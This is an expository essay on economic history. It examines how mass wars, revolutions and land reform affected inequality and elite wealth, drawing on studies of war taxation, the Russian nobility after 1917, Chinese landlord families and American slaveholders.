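That comparison could mislead if the countries that fought were already inclined to tax the rich, or if rates were rising everywhere. Scheve and Stasavage therefore divided the two centuries into five-year periods and estimated an equation whose main terms are

T(country, period) = β × W(previous period) + country effect + period effect

T is the top tax rate, and W is 1 if the country fought a mass war in the previous period and 0 otherwise. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries such as Sweden and Switzerland. The period effect removes anything that moved all countries together, such as a world depression. The coefficient β, the extra rise in countries that mobilized, was about 17 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.5. A second version replaces the country effect with the country's previous tax rate. It gives 15 points and implies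 that half of the increase remained fifteen years later. Extending the vote to all men made almost no difference in the first version and slightly lowered the rate in the second.

The timing in Canada fits the argument well. Its finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. In May the government announced conscription, and in July it introduced an income tax bill. Britain's wartime taxes also fell much harder on the rich than on others. Between 1913 and 1918, total taxes rose from 4 to 8 percent of a £200 income and from 8 to 51 percent of a £50,000 income. By 1941 they took 15 percent of the smaller income and 91 percent of the larger.

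Scheve and Stasavage also considered simpler explanations. The governments most desperate for money did not tax the rich the most, as they should have if they were taxing them out of need. Taxes on the rich rose as strongly in Britain and the United States as in France, where the destruction was greater. They should have risen more in France if wartime destruction had left the rich too weak to resist.

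Their evidence that fairness was the reason is weaker than their evidence that war raised taxes. If voters' sense of fairness was the reason, we would expect mobilization to have raised taxes more in democracies. In the first version of the equation, mobilization added about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and only 1 point elsewhere. In the second version, the figures are 16 and 11, and the difference could easily be chance. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, objects that comparing national tax rates cannot show why war raised taxes, and looks instead at whether British districts that lost more men demanded more progressive taxes. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, put more weight on the power of the elite. In a panel of up to 18 countries, they find that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the elite lacked the economic resources to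 prevent it.

Payne's explanation is also about power, but the power of workers. Governments needed workers as soldiers and in arms factories, so workers could demand votes, union rights and welfare. Something similar happened after the Black Death, when disease rather than the army made labor scarce. Payne's explanation could account for rising wages as well as taxes, and it is compatible with the argument about fairness.

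### Wars that enriched the winners

Most earlier wars lacked these mechanisms. A conquering army usually took land from one elite and gave it to another. After 1066, William the Conqueror's followers took over the estates of the English nobility, and by 1086 only a handful of English lords still held large estates directly from the king. The peasants who worked the land were no better off under their new landlords.

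Even a long and expensive war could be good for the rich if the state paid for it by borrowing from them. Britain taxed incomes during the Napoleonic Wars but abolished the tax in 1816, the year after Waterloo. It went on paying interest on an enormous debt, largely out of taxes on goods that everyone bought. Prices fell after the war, so the interest was worth more than wealthy bondholders had expected. After 1918, high income taxes took back much of the interest paid to British bondholders, while inflation destroyed most of the value of French and German government bonds.

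Whether a war raises taxes on the rich seems to depend more on the share of the population that fights than on the war's cost or the number of men involved. About 2.7 million Americans served in Vietnam, but they were little more than 1 percent of the population, spread over many years, and taxes on the rich did not surge. Scheve and Stasavage restrict their argument to wars in which a substantial part of the population has to fight, and Scheve doubts that future wars will need mass armies.

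### Deaths among the British elite

English nobles probably died about half as often as their tenants in the plague of 1348, but members of the British elite who served in the First World War died more often than other soldiers. About 12 percent of all men who served in Britain's forces were killed. Lexden, a Conservative peer and historian, gives the figure for peers and the sons of peers who served as one in five. Exeter College, Oxford, lost 143 of the 771 members who saw active service, or 18.5 percent, The Independent reports. Seldon (2013), in *The real Eton Rifles*, puts the death rate of men from Britain's expensive private schools at nearly twice that of other British soldiers.

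Their rank explains most of the difference. The *Roll of Honour 1914–1918* of Corpus Christi College, Oxford, notes that the college's recruits quickly became junior officers, who led from the front and generally did not live long. These rates cover only men who served. The gap in death rates between all young men of the two classes was probably wider, because many miners and munitions workers stayed at home and army doctors rejected many poor men as unfit.

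The British upper class suffered exceptional losses in the trenches, but these deaths did little to level wealth or change the class's position. When an heir was killed in France, the estate usually went to a brother, a nephew or a daughter, and Parliament reduced the death duties on the estates of men killed in the war. Some families did sell their land. One well-known estimate is that a quarter of England's land changed hands in the few years after 1918, much of it bought by the tenants who farmed it, though later historians think the total was considerably smaller. Falling farm incomes and higher taxes probably did more to cause those sales than the loss of sons.

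### Waldenström and Piketty on what reduced inequality

Piketty's account of the twentieth century is close to Scheidel's. He argues that wars, depression and the taxes that came with them reduced the fortunes of the rich, and that inequality rose again once governments cut those taxes after 1980. In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), the Swedish economist Daniel Waldenström argues that this account overemphasizes the losses of the rich, and that wealth inequality fell mainly because ordinary people acquired wealth of their own.

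Waldenström (2025) reports in *Position Paper on Wealth inequality and inheritance taxation* that only 20 to 30 percent of Western households owned their homes around 1900. By the late twentieth century the share was often 50 to 70 percent, and workers had also built up pension funds. According to the Independent Institute's review of his book, homes and funded pensions made up about a quarter of private wealth in 1890 and nearly three quarters in 2010. Comparing 1910 with 1980, Waldenström finds that the top 1 percent's share fell because the poorest 90 percent gained wealth, not because the top 1 percent became poorer. Sweden and Spain stayed out of both world wars, yet their top wealth shares fell over the long run much as they did in France, Germany and Britain.

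Some peaceful leveling also happened before 1914. Iacono cites studies that found falling inequality in Norway between 1892 and 1914 and in Finland between 1850 and 1900. He describes the Finnish case as free of disasters, but a famine killed about 8 percent of Finns in the late 1860s, so Norway is the better example.

The neutral countries are a serious problem for the view that destruction caused the leveling. They are less of a problem for the view that the wars caused it by changing politics, because governments in neutral countries also faced high military spending, rationing and stronger labor movements. But explaining the neutral countries this way makes the theory hard to disprove, as do Scheidel's claims about bystander countries.

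Comparing 1910 with 1980 can also hide losses that the rich later recovered. Suppose the richest 1 percent own 60 of a country's 100 units of wealth. A war halves their fortunes and leaves everyone else with 40, so the top share falls to 43 percent. Over the next thirty years the rich double their wealth to 60, while everyone else, helped by mortgages and pensions, reaches 240. The top share is now 20 percent, although the rich own as much as they did before the war. If the war had never happened and the rich had still doubled their wealth, they would own 120 units and their share would be 33 percent. In this example, it took both the losses of the rich and the spread of ownership to bring the share down to 20 percent.

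In an earlier paper, *The End of the Rentiers* (2017), Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal mainly examine whether the rich could have recovered sooner. They used the inheritance records of individual Parisians from 1842 to 1957 to distinguish people's losses from the taxes they paid afterwards. They conclude that with the losses alone, the distribution of wealth in Paris and the spending of its rich would have returned more easily to what they were before 1914. They call the new tax system the century's "real innovation" in reducing wealth inequality.

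British tax rates show how this could work. An heir with £1 million invested at 4 percent had an income of £40,000. In 1913 taxes took about 8 percent of it, so an heir who spent £25,000 a year could add nearly £12,000 to the fortune. In 1937 taxes took about 55 percent and left £18,000. To keep spending £25,000, the heir had to sell £7,000 of assets every year, so the fortune shrank even without further losses from war or inflation.

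Waldenström accepts that high taxes curbed some large fortunes, but he notes that over the century taxes rose most on wages. That is true of total revenue, but it is weak evidence of the rates that the very richest paid. Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal, two of Piketty's co-authors, support Waldenström. They studied the bequests of almost 800,000 Parisians between 1807 and 1977 and found that inequality declined only slowly. Piketty had himself described the rise of a property-owning middle class in 2014 and thought it one of the most important changes of the century. The two sides agree about much of what happened and disagree mainly about how far it depended on the wars.

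Wartime policy may have helped to spread home ownership. In Japan the tenant protections of 1941 stayed in force until 1992 and discouraged building houses for rent, so more families bought. Japan is also the clearest exception to Waldenström's claim, based on Western countries, that the rich did not necessarily become much poorer. His account probably explains most of the leveling in Sweden and a good part of it elsewhere after 1950. It cannot explain why the top 1 percent in Japan lost two thirds of their income share in seven years, when few ordinary Japanese were acquiring anything.

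## The Russian Revolution and the former upper classes

The First World War cost the rich of Western Europe much of their income. In Russia it also brought down the monarchy, and the Bolsheviks, the communists who took power in November 1917, set out to abolish private wealth. Within a few years Russia's nobles and industrialists had lost their property, their offices and most of their legal rights. Yet many nobles stayed and found work under the Soviet government, and there is some evidence that families educated before 1917 still had an advantage generations later.

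In this section, "the elite" means the nobility (about 1.5 percent of the population in the 1897 census) and the owners of large businesses. The income figures refer to the richest 1 or 10 percent, many of whom were not nobles.

### Inequality before 1917

Nafziger and Lindert (2012), in *Russian Inequality on the Eve of Revolution*, found that Russian income inequality in 1904 was middling for its time, which may seem surprising for a country nearing a communist revolution. Russia had no income tax, so they built a social table for the fifty provinces of European Russia. The table groups people by legal estate (noble, merchant, peasant and so on), occupation, and whether they lived in town or country. Its income figures come from land surveys, wage records, studies of peasant budgets and a Finance Ministry inquiry into high incomes.

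The resulting Gini coefficient is 0.36, and the top 1 percent of households received 13.5 percent of income. England in 1867 was more unequal, and so are China and the United States today.

Land was far more concentrated than income. Its Gini was 0.88 among individual private owners, but 0.60 when the land that peasants held through their villages is included. Most peasants had a share of this communal land, and Russia had plenty of land relative to its population. Both probably limited income inequality. Only a third of noble households owned any land, and the rest lived mostly on salaries or what remained of family money. By 1914 the nobility had sold roughly half of the land it had kept when the tsar abolished serfdom in 1861.

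These figures are for income before tax, and the tax system favored the rich. The government raised more than three times as much from taxes on goods such as salt and sugar as from direct taxes on property and companies. Inequality was also much higher in the provinces of Moscow and St Petersburg, where the Gini exceeded 0.5 and the revolution began.

### How the upper classes lost their property

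Peasants began taking the land before the Bolsheviks came to power. After the tsar abdicated in March 1917, villagers stopped paying rent, cut timber in private forests and grazed their animals on estate meadows. By autumn, crowds in the central provinces were dividing up whole estates and burning manor houses, partly so that the owners would have nothing to return to. The old police force had dissolved, and most soldiers were peasants who wanted land themselves, so landowners had nobody to protect them.

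The day after they seized power, the Bolsheviks issued a Land Decree that abolished private landownership without compensation and left local committees to share out the estates. They had few officials in the countryside, so the decree largely legalized the land seizures peasants were already carrying out. Villagers also took back land from richer peasants who had left the commune, making holdings within villages more equal. But peasants had farmed most of the land before the revolution as owners or tenants, so each person gained little, often less than half a hectare.

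Later that month the government abolished the nobility as a legal estate, along with its organizations. It then moved on to wealth in the towns:

- **December 1917.** It nationalized the private banks. Officials opened safe-deposit boxes and confiscated the gold they found.
- **February 1918.** It cancelled the old state's debts. Small Russian savers got some protection, but foreign bondholders got none.
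- **April 1918.** It abolished inheritance except for small estates.
- **June 1918.** It nationalized large-scale industry.
- **August 1918.** It abolished private ownership of larger buildings in the cities.

Inflation destroyed most of the cash that people had left, as prices rose more than ten thousandfold between 1914 and 1921.

Owners who had spread their money around were therefore little safer than those who had kept it in land. A noble who had sold his estate in 1912 and bought government bonds and a block of flats in Moscow lost the bonds in February 1918 and the flats in August. Jewelry was easier to hide, and many families lived for years by selling it piece by piece. (The Chinese communists took property from landlords and businessmen too, though over a longer period.)

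The constitution of 1918 took the vote from people who lived on income from property or hired labor. Rendle explains in *The Problems of ‘Becoming Soviet’* that the vote was worth little, but people who lost it were also more likely to lose jobs, housing, rations, medical care and places in education, and they paid higher taxes. At various times between 1 and 10 percent of the population had this status, and nobles were a small part of the group. Between a quarter and half of those who appealed regained their rights. Few nobles appealed, because they could not dispute their parentage the way a shopkeeper could dispute what counted as trade.

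Arrests and killings increased from late 1918. Smith's *Former People* describes the secret police bursting into the Moscow house of Count Sergei Sheremetev that November. Sheremetev was seventy-three, had sat on the tsar's State Council, and was close to death from gangrene. Estimates of how many people the secret police executed by 1922 range from tens of thousands to well over 100,000. Many of the victims were peasants and workers, so these totals do not show how many nobles died.

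### How many nobles stayed

The Moscow Times' *The Noble Survivors* (2017) reports that most of the old elite emigrated during the civil war of 1918–21. In a review of Smith's book quoted by the bookseller Powell's, Michael Scammell puts the share of "White Russians" who stayed at 10 percent. The term loosely covers opponents of the Bolsheviks and their families, so the figure is a poor guide to how many nobles stayed.

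Both claims probably fit the great titled families better than the nobility as a whole. The 1897 census implies that about 1.9 million people belonged to noble families, including those of officials and officers whose rank was not hereditary. *Emigration (Russian Empire)* (Peeling 2014) cites estimates that between 1 and 3 million former subjects of the empire, of nearly every class, had settled abroad by 1921. If most nobles had left, they would have made up at least about a third of the émigrés on the highest estimate and nearly all of them on the lowest. Neither proportion seems likely, because the émigrés also included soldiers from the defeated anti-Bolshevik armies, professionals, merchants, craftsmen and peasants.

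Some nobles ended up outside Russia without emigrating, because the border changed. More than a quarter of the empire's hereditary nobles spoke Polish as their first language, and many of them lived in what became independent Poland.

There is no reliable count of the nobles who died. The secret police shot some, many men died as officers in the world war or the civil war, and others died of hunger or typhus.

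Emigrants generally lost their position as well as their property. Some had crossed the Black Sea on crowded evacuation ships, where many died. According to Peeling, those who reached Berlin, Paris or the Manchurian city of Harbin often had to take poorly paid work they had never done before, and their legal status was insecure. Many expected the Bolsheviks to fall soon and thought of themselves as temporary exiles. Of those who stayed, some had been lucky or kept a low profile, and others could not afford to leave, according to The New York Review of Books.

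### The fall in the top tenth's share of income

*From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) provides the longest series on Russian incomes. In it, the top tenth's share of income falls from about 47 percent in 1905 to about 22 percent in 1928. The series has no estimate for the years in between, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from the land seizures of 1917, the nationalizations of 1918 or the ruin of the economy that followed.

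The top tenth's share of income before the revolution is also uncertain. In Nafziger and Lindert's estimates for 1904, the richest fifth of households received slightly less than half of all income. The poorer half of that fifth must have received at least 6 percent, because they were richer than everyone in the bottom 80 percent. That leaves at most 44 percent for the top tenth, and the true figure was probably well below that, given a Gini coefficient of only 0.36. Some of the disagreement with the 47 percent estimate may come from different ways of counting households and adults. If the top tenth began with 35 percent instead of 47, its share fell by about a third rather than by more than half.

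The rich lost their share of income because the state and the peasants had taken the property that produced their rents, dividends and interest. The fall in Russia's average income, from perhaps five times subsistence before the war to about twice subsistence by 1921, did not by itself force this leveling. At twice subsistence the highest feasible Gini is 0.5, still above the 0.36 of 1904, so a rich class could in principle have kept its share of the smaller total.

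Soviet figures are also misleading because they record money incomes, which only partly determined how well people lived. Novokmet and colleagues call monetary inequality under communism unusually and "to some extent artificially" low. Suppose a worker earns 100 rubles a month and an official earns 200. The worker can spend only 40 rubles in the state shops before they run out of goods. He spends the other 60 at a market where prices are three times as high, so in total he gets goods worth 60 rubles at official prices. The official spends all 200 rubles in a special shop that never runs out, and also has a flat and a car that would cost 100 rubles a month. He consumes five times as much as the worker, but the figures show only that he earns twice as much.

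The size of such privileges varied over the Soviet period, and nobody has a full record of them. They reduce the measured leveling but do not cancel it, since even a senior official could not own a factory or leave an estate to his children. Officials also lost most of their privileges if they lost their posts.

### What happened to everyone else

Ordinary Russians also suffered during the leveling. Between 7 and 10 million people probably died in the civil war and the famine at its end, far more of them from hunger and disease than in battle. The famine of 1921–22 alone killed about 5 million, mainly along the Volga and in southern Ukraine. Its causes included drought and the Bolsheviks' earlier seizure of grain from peasants to feed the army and the cities, which left villages without reserves and peasants with little reason to sow more than they needed.

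Townspeople went hungry as well. Petrograd (now St Petersburg) lost about two thirds of its population between 1917 and 1920, largely because workers returned to their villages to find food. Those who stayed burned furniture and wooden houses for heat. A worker there had gained relative to the nobles, including in rations, but was much poorer than in 1913.

The peasants kept the estates for little more than ten years. From 1929, Stalin's government forced the peasants into collective farms, and in 1930 and 1931 it deported about 1.8 million people as supposed rich peasants. The famine of 1932–33 killed between 5 and 9 million people, mainly in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, while the state kept exporting grain. By then the state was taking more grain from many villages than the landlords ever had.

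Survivors and their children eventually became better off. Novokmet and colleagues put income per adult in Russia at 35 to 40 percent of the Western European level before 1914 and as much as 65 percent after the Second World War. They attribute the increase to industrialization, mass schooling, and poor growth in the West between the wars. The improvement came decades after the leveling, and millions of people had died by then.

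### Former nobles in Soviet institutions

The new state needed people who could read, keep accounts, survey land and command troops, and most of its supporters could do none of these. Rendle reports that about a fifth of the bureaucrats and technical staff of the 1920s came from the old regime. At the People's Commissariat of Agriculture, the ministry responsible for the land that nobles had lost, around 35 percent of the leadership had noble backgrounds. Thousands of the tsar's officers also served in the Red Army.

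Even landowners did not disappear at once. Some 11 to 12 percent stayed on their former estates into the mid-1920s, though they kept only a place to live and some land to farm. A few still lived in the manor house. The government began a campaign to remove them in 1925 and expelled thousands, but up to 40 percent of them remained until collectivization.

Rendle's main sources are the autobiographies of former nobles. Ekaterina Meshcherskaia's mother, a princess, found work in 1918 as a cook at a waterworks near Moscow. The managers noticed that she could read and made her a supervisor. Within little more than a year she was back in Moscow giving singing lessons, while her daughter taught music. The Bolsheviks had taken the family's property, but the mother still had skills from her education that they and their supporters were willing to pay for.

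Relatives also helped one another. By 1919, seven members of the Bobrinskoi family, eleven Golitsyns and six Trubetskois were living on the Bobrinskois' estate at Bogoroditsk, south of Moscow. Some worked in local offices or taught in schools, and their wages and rations helped feed those too young or too old to work. When rations failed to arrive, they bartered with peasants for food. This gave them only limited protection. The Bolsheviks shot Lev Bobrinskoi's twin brothers in 1920, and Lev died in prison two years later.

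Universities officially excluded people without voting rights, but enforcement was haphazard. Lidiia Zemlianin, whose father had been a tsarist officer, failed to get into a Moscow institute in 1930. She worked as a seamstress for five years, attended night school and then entered university as a "worker". Her future husband, also a noble, had entered as a "worker" too, after mining coal.

These opportunities narrowed as the state trained its own specialists. It purged many of the old ones in 1928, and in 1933 officials refused many nobles the new internal passports they needed to live in the main cities. After an assassin killed the Leningrad party leader in December 1934, the police drew up lists of "former people", the official term for members of the old upper classes. Their targets included 4,833 heads of families. Of these, 1,434 were nobles, including 67 princes, 44 counts and 106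 barons. One of the princes worked at a milk plant, another painted houses, and a count was an unskilled factory worker. Almost all the targets were poor, according to the reports on them.

The Leningrad lists are better evidence than the memoirs for what happened to the nobility as a whole. Memoirists had survived, and many came from famous families with useful connections. The lists cover only people the police found, so they leave out nobles who had managed to hide their origins. They still suggest that many nobles had stayed in Russia, and that few of those listed had remained in the elite.

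### The argument that educated families kept their advantage

Tomila Lankina, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, thinks historians have paid too much attention to the aristocrats and too little to the much larger educated middle class. Lankina (2021) argues that the families who were ahead before 1917 largely stayed ahead under communism, in *Theorizing Post-Revolutionary Social Resilience*, the opening chapter of her book *The Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia*. She focuses mainly on the *meshchane*, the legal estate of ordinary townspeople, which included artisans, small traders and clerks and made up about 11 percent of the population. They were the largest of what she calls the educated estates, which also included merchants, clergy and nobles. Peasants made up 77 percent of the population, according to *The Surprising Persistence of Pre-Communist Social Structures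 in Russia*, Stanford University's summary of a talk she gave.

In her account, the advantage passed through institutions that the Bolsheviks took over without replacing their staff. By 1917 many Russian towns had good secondary schools, hospitals, learned societies and professional associations. The revolution removed the tsar's police and ministries, but doctors, teachers and engineers kept working because the new government could not do without them. These professionals raised their children among books and helped them into similar jobs. Official forms now listed these families as "Soviet intelligentsia", a broad label for people in non-manual work, so their earlier status disappeared from the statistics.

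To test this, she compared districts by their share of *meshchane* in the 1897 census. Districts with more *meshchane* had better-educated populations, more professionals and more entrepreneurs during and after the Soviet period. But district figures cannot show that the same families were responsible. A town with many *meshchane* in 1897 probably also had better schools and more trade, which could have benefited newcomers even if every old family had left. Lankina therefore also used interviews with descendants and archives from Samara, a city on the Volga, to trace how particular families and networks survived. This is more direct evidence, although descendants who can be found and are willing to talk may come from the more successful families.

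Hanson, in *Integrating Continuity and Change in the Study of Soviet Society*, calls the book the best he has read on the Soviet system in many years and finds its main conclusion largely convincing. But he argues that she underestimates how much changed. Stalin's new industrial cities gave millions of peasants and workers a way to move up socially, and Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev all rose through the party from such backgrounds. Hanson also points out that survivors of any revolution keep their upbringing and some of their friends, so if that were enough to show that a society had not been transformed, no revolution could transform one.

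He adds that Lankina treats the privileges of Soviet professionals as proof that the Bolsheviks did not mean what they said. But neither Lenin nor Stalin had promised equality. Party doctrine dismissed it as a "petty bourgeois" idea.

The growth of professional jobs explains much of this disagreement. Suppose a town has 100 educated families and 900 peasant families, each with one child. Before the revolution, the town has 50 professional jobs, and children from educated families get 45 of them. Under Soviet rule it has 200, of which 70 go to children from educated families and 130 to children of peasants. A child from an educated family is still almost five times as likely as a peasant's child to enter a profession, as Lankina would expect. But 65 percent of professionals now come from peasant families, up from 10 percent, which is the change Hanson emphasizes.

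*Elite Circulation in Russia* (Boudoussier 2024) provides a more direct test, using the 1,602 responses to a survey that Lankina and two colleagues commissioned in 2019. The odds of having had a parent in a senior managerial post in Soviet times were 2.8 times as high for people who reported a noble ancestor as for others with otherwise similar ancestry. For people who reported a priest among their ancestors, the same comparison gives a ratio of about ten. Having ancestors among the *meshchane*, merchants or peasants made no statistically significant difference.

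The lack of an effect for *meshchane* weakens Lankina's argument less than it seems to, because she is mainly concerned with education and the professions, and most doctors and teachers never held a senior post. The clergy result fits her argument well, because priests were literate and sent their sons to church schools but owned little that the state could seize.

The survey depends on people's knowledge of their ancestors. Boudoussier notes that 8.3 percent of respondents claimed noble ancestry, although nobles were only 1.5 percent of the population in 1897. Some respondents probably exaggerated, but the figures are compatible. Someone with eight ancestors alive in 1897, each with a 1.5 percent chance of being noble, would have an 11 percent chance of having at least one noble ancestor. The answers about peasants are harder to believe, because only about half of respondents reported a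 peasant ancestor when nearly everyone should have had one.

Such errors could produce the link between noble ancestry and high office. Families that did well may have kept better records or been more willing to claim descent from a count, while families that did badly may have hidden their records and forgotten the ancestor. The survey also leaves out nobles who emigrated or died childless. It is fair evidence that some noble families who stayed did unusually well, but it cannot show how the average noble family of 1917 fared.

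### Private fortunes after 1991

Many senators were ruined when the western Roman state collapsed, because the state had protected their property. When the Soviet state collapsed in 1991, there were almost no large legal fortunes to lose. The state owned the factories, mines and oil fields, and they went to people well placed to take them over. In 1992 the government began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares, but many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers often gained control of the firms they ran. In 1995 and 1996 a few bankers acquired major oil and metal companies at very low prices in return for lending money to the government. Inflation had by then wiped out most ordinary people's savings.

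Inequality therefore rose steeply as the Soviet state collapsed, the opposite of what we would expect from Scheidel's account of state collapse. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that by the 2010s the top 1 percent received 20 to 25 percent of all income, at least as much as in the United States. They corrected official household surveys, which had missed much of the increase, using tax data on high incomes that Russia began to publish in 2008. They also found that inequality had grown much more in Russia than in China or the former communist countries of Eastern Europe, and they link the difference to how Russia privatized.

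Much of the new wealth left the country. Russia exported far more than it imported between 1990 and 2015, so it should have built up very large foreign assets, but official statistics show only modest ones. Novokmet and colleagues used this gap and unexplained entries in Russia's international accounts to estimate that rich Russians held wealth abroad worth about 85 percent of a year's national income. That was roughly equal to all the financial assets households held inside Russia, and about three times the country's official net foreign reserves. They stress that any such estimate is approximate because the owners have tried to hide the money.

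Few of the new rich were heirs of the old nobility. Former Soviet officials remained prominent in regional government through the 1990s, and Russia never adopted a general law returning property seized after 1917 to the owners' descendants. Some noble families had kept their education and memories, but they never recovered their estates.

The new fortunes were also much easier to move than the old ones. A landowner in 1917 could carry little more than jewelry across the border, while an oil company's owner could keep shares and bank accounts in Switzerland or Cyprus. Wealth held abroad is safer from a revolution at home but depends on foreign governments, which froze the assets of many rich Russians after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

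## How Chinese landlord and American slaveholding families recovered

Historians of the Russian nobility depend on memoirs, police lists and what people today say about their ancestors, but for two other dispossessed elites, Chinese landlords and American slaveholders, economists have compared large samples of families over three generations. Chinese communists took the landlords' land between 1947 and 1953. In the United States, by the end of the Civil War in 1865, emancipation had wiped out the wealth that white Southerners held in slaves. Yet the grandchildren of both groups did at least as well as the people the economists compared them with.

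"The elite" here means, for China, families that the communists classed as landlords or rich peasants, roughly the top tenth of the rural population. For the American South, it means slaveholders, who made up 21 percent of white households.

### Land reform and class labels in China

Communist officials sorted the households of each village into classes, from landlord down to poor peasant and hired laborer, mainly by how much land they owned and whether they worked it themselves. The officials then took the landlords' land and shared it out. At public meetings, villagers accused landlords of cruelty and often beat them. Estimates of the number of landlords killed range from several hundred thousand to several million.

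In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alesina, Seror and colleagues digitized the official histories of Chinese counties to measure how land ownership changed. Landlords owned more than six times as much land per household as everyone else before the redistribution, and no more than poor peasants afterwards. The average Gini coefficient for land within counties fell from 0.5 to below 0.1. Within a few years, the government merged the peasants' new plots into collective farms.

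The class labels lasted much longer than the plots. Children inherited their father's label, and officials consulted it when choosing people for schools, jobs and Communist Party membership. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies of communism, the government closed the country's secondary schools and universities. When universities resumed admissions in the early 1970s, they relied on political recommendations, which few children of landlords could get. Some families did not survive. In Daxing, a county outside Beijing, local militants killed 325 people from landlord and other "enemy" households within a few days in 1966, including infants.

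China brought back university entrance exams in 1977 and dropped most of the class labels in 1979. Over the next decade it also allowed private farming and business again.

### The equalized parents and their children

Alesina and colleagues divided rural Chinese into three generations. The grandparents, born before about 1940, grew up before the revolution. The parents, born between about 1940 and 1965, lived through the confiscations and the school closures. The children reached their teens around the end of the Cultural Revolution or later. For the parents and children, they used the China Family Panel Studies, a large national household survey, and identified elite families by the grandparents' class labels. These labels are probably more reliable than a Russian family's memory of a noble ancestor, because they affected the families' lives for about thirty years.

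The parents had no advantage left. They had as much schooling as other people their age, or perhaps slightly less. They were more likely to have gone hungry in the famine that followed collectivization, and much less likely to belong to the Communist Party.

Their children were ahead again by 2010. Alesina and colleagues estimated the children's income advantage at 17 percent in April 2020, 16 percent that August, and 12 percent in the latest version of their work, which McGill University's *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2023) summarizes. The grandchildren of the old elite have also completed over 11 percent more years of schooling than other people, who average eight years, a difference of almost a year.

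An average advantage of 12 percent is surprising after such thorough confiscation, but it is much smaller than the advantage the old landlords had. In the August 2020 draft, Alesina and colleagues calculated that someone with elite grandparents had a 14.5 percent chance of being in the top tenth of incomes, compared with 10 percent if ancestry made no difference. About 85 of every 100 grandchildren were therefore outside their grandparents' group. They compared the Chinese figure with 14.1 percent in the United States and 11.1 percent in Canada, but the American figure is extrapolated from two generations. The latest version also has a smaller income gap, which implies a lower Chinese figure that may no longer exceed the American one.

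We also don't know how the same families would have done without a revolution. Genealogies suggest that people seldom changed rank in China between 1300 and 1900, so the revolution may have cut the elite's advantage substantially without ending it.

The leveling of property seems to have lasted even as the grandchildren of former landlords moved back up within their counties. Alesina and colleagues used the 2000 census to measure inequality in housing and found that the counties with the most unequal landownership before the revolution had become the most equal, even after allowing for the growth of towns.

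### Values, skills and kin in China

Hidden wealth probably doesn't explain the grandchildren's advantage, because private assets were illegal until the 1980s and few villagers could have moved money abroad. The researchers know of no policy that favored the old elite once the reforms began, so the remaining explanation is what families could pass on at home.

The grandchildren of the elite are more individualistic than their neighbors, less opposed to inequality and more likely to think that effort brings success. They also work longer hours on weekdays and take less leisure at weekends. When Alesina and colleagues compare people with the same schooling and attitudes, most of the income gap disappears.

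That result alone does not prove that attitudes raised incomes, since people who have done well may come to believe in hard work afterwards. A second test is more persuasive. If parents pass on these attitudes, the differences should be largest among people who spent the most time with their parents. The differences are in fact much larger among people who still live with their parents, and absent among those whose parents died early. The early deaths are better evidence, because people have less control over when their parents die than over whether to live with them.

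The parents worked longer hours than their neighbors, though they were not significantly more likely to tell interviewers that effort mattered, perhaps because they had learned to keep such opinions to themselves. Their children could have learned from watching them. Inherited ability or personality could also explain some of the pattern, but Alesina and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for or against this.

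Their first drafts emphasized values, but the 2023 version gives more weight to knowledge, skills and relatives. Some descendants of the elite moved to places with better opportunities, while others stayed and benefited from kin networks that had survived. In the parents' generation, an uncle with a bad class label could do little to help, but once private business was legal, he might lend money or recommend a nephew for a job.

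Guangyu Huang is the most extreme case. His grandfather, a rich landlord in Guangdong, lost most of his land. His father had no formal education and barely made a living from persimmon oil, and as a small child Huang collected trash with his siblings. In 1987 he founded the electronics retailer GOME, which for a time made him the richest man in mainland China. He is not a typical landlord's grandchild, and the timing of the reforms seems to explain his career better than a shopkeeper's habits do.

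### What American slaveholders lost

About half the wealth of the South before the Civil War consisted of enslaved people. Their market value in 1860 was $2.7 billion, more than half of the United States' annual output. Slaveholders received no compensation for emancipation, except in the District of Columbia. A Georgia planter complained that "we have virtually lost [everything]".

Unlike Chinese landlords, most planters kept their land. Some politicians proposed to confiscate the estates of leading rebels and give freed families forty acres each, but the chance of land reform had passed by 1866. But by 1870 the price of land had fallen by 60 percent in the five main cotton states and by 15 percent in the rest of the South.

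Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) report in a draft of their study that between 1860 and 1870 the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 percent at the median and by 75 percent at the 90th percentile. They also report that a household at the 90th percentile went from 14 times as rich as the median household to 10 times as rich. These figures are inconsistent, because losses of that size would have brought the ratio below 6. The rich clearly lost proportionally more, but the amount of leveling among whites is uncertain. The figures also leave out the nearly 4 million people freed by emancipation, so leveling across the whole population must have been greater.

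### Comparing equally rich families

Ager and colleagues compared households that were at the same percentile of wealth in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. Comparing slaveholders with other white Southerners would have been misleading, because slaveholders were richer to begin with and perhaps better educated or better at business.

Suppose two planters each own $20,000 of property. One has $12,000 in slaves and $8,000 in land, and the other has $2,000 in slaves and $18,000 in land. After emancipation the first has $8,000 left and the second $18,000. If land then loses 60 percent of its value, they have $3,200 and $7,200. Both are much poorer, but the first has lost more because he held more of his wealth in slaves, which probably has little to do with his talents. If money keeps families on top, his sons and grandsons should do worse than the other planter's.

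Ager and colleagues linked men across censuses by name, age and state of birth, and identified slaveholders in two ways. One method used surnames, because in a given county some names, such as Barksdale, belonged to larger slaveholders than others, such as Bentley. The other matched individual men to the 1860 census schedule of slave owners. The table uses estimates from the second method. The paper's online appendix gives them as differences in logarithms, converted here to percentages. Each figure compares a group with equally rich owners of a single slave.

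| Slaves owned in 1860* | Owners' wealth, 1870 | Sons' estimated wealth, 1900 | Grandsons' estimated income, 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | −8% | +1% | +2% |
| 4–5 | −19% | 0% | +2% |
| 6–8 | −21% | −2% | +2% |
| 9–17 | −33% | −7% | +3% |

*Owners of 18 or more are not shown.

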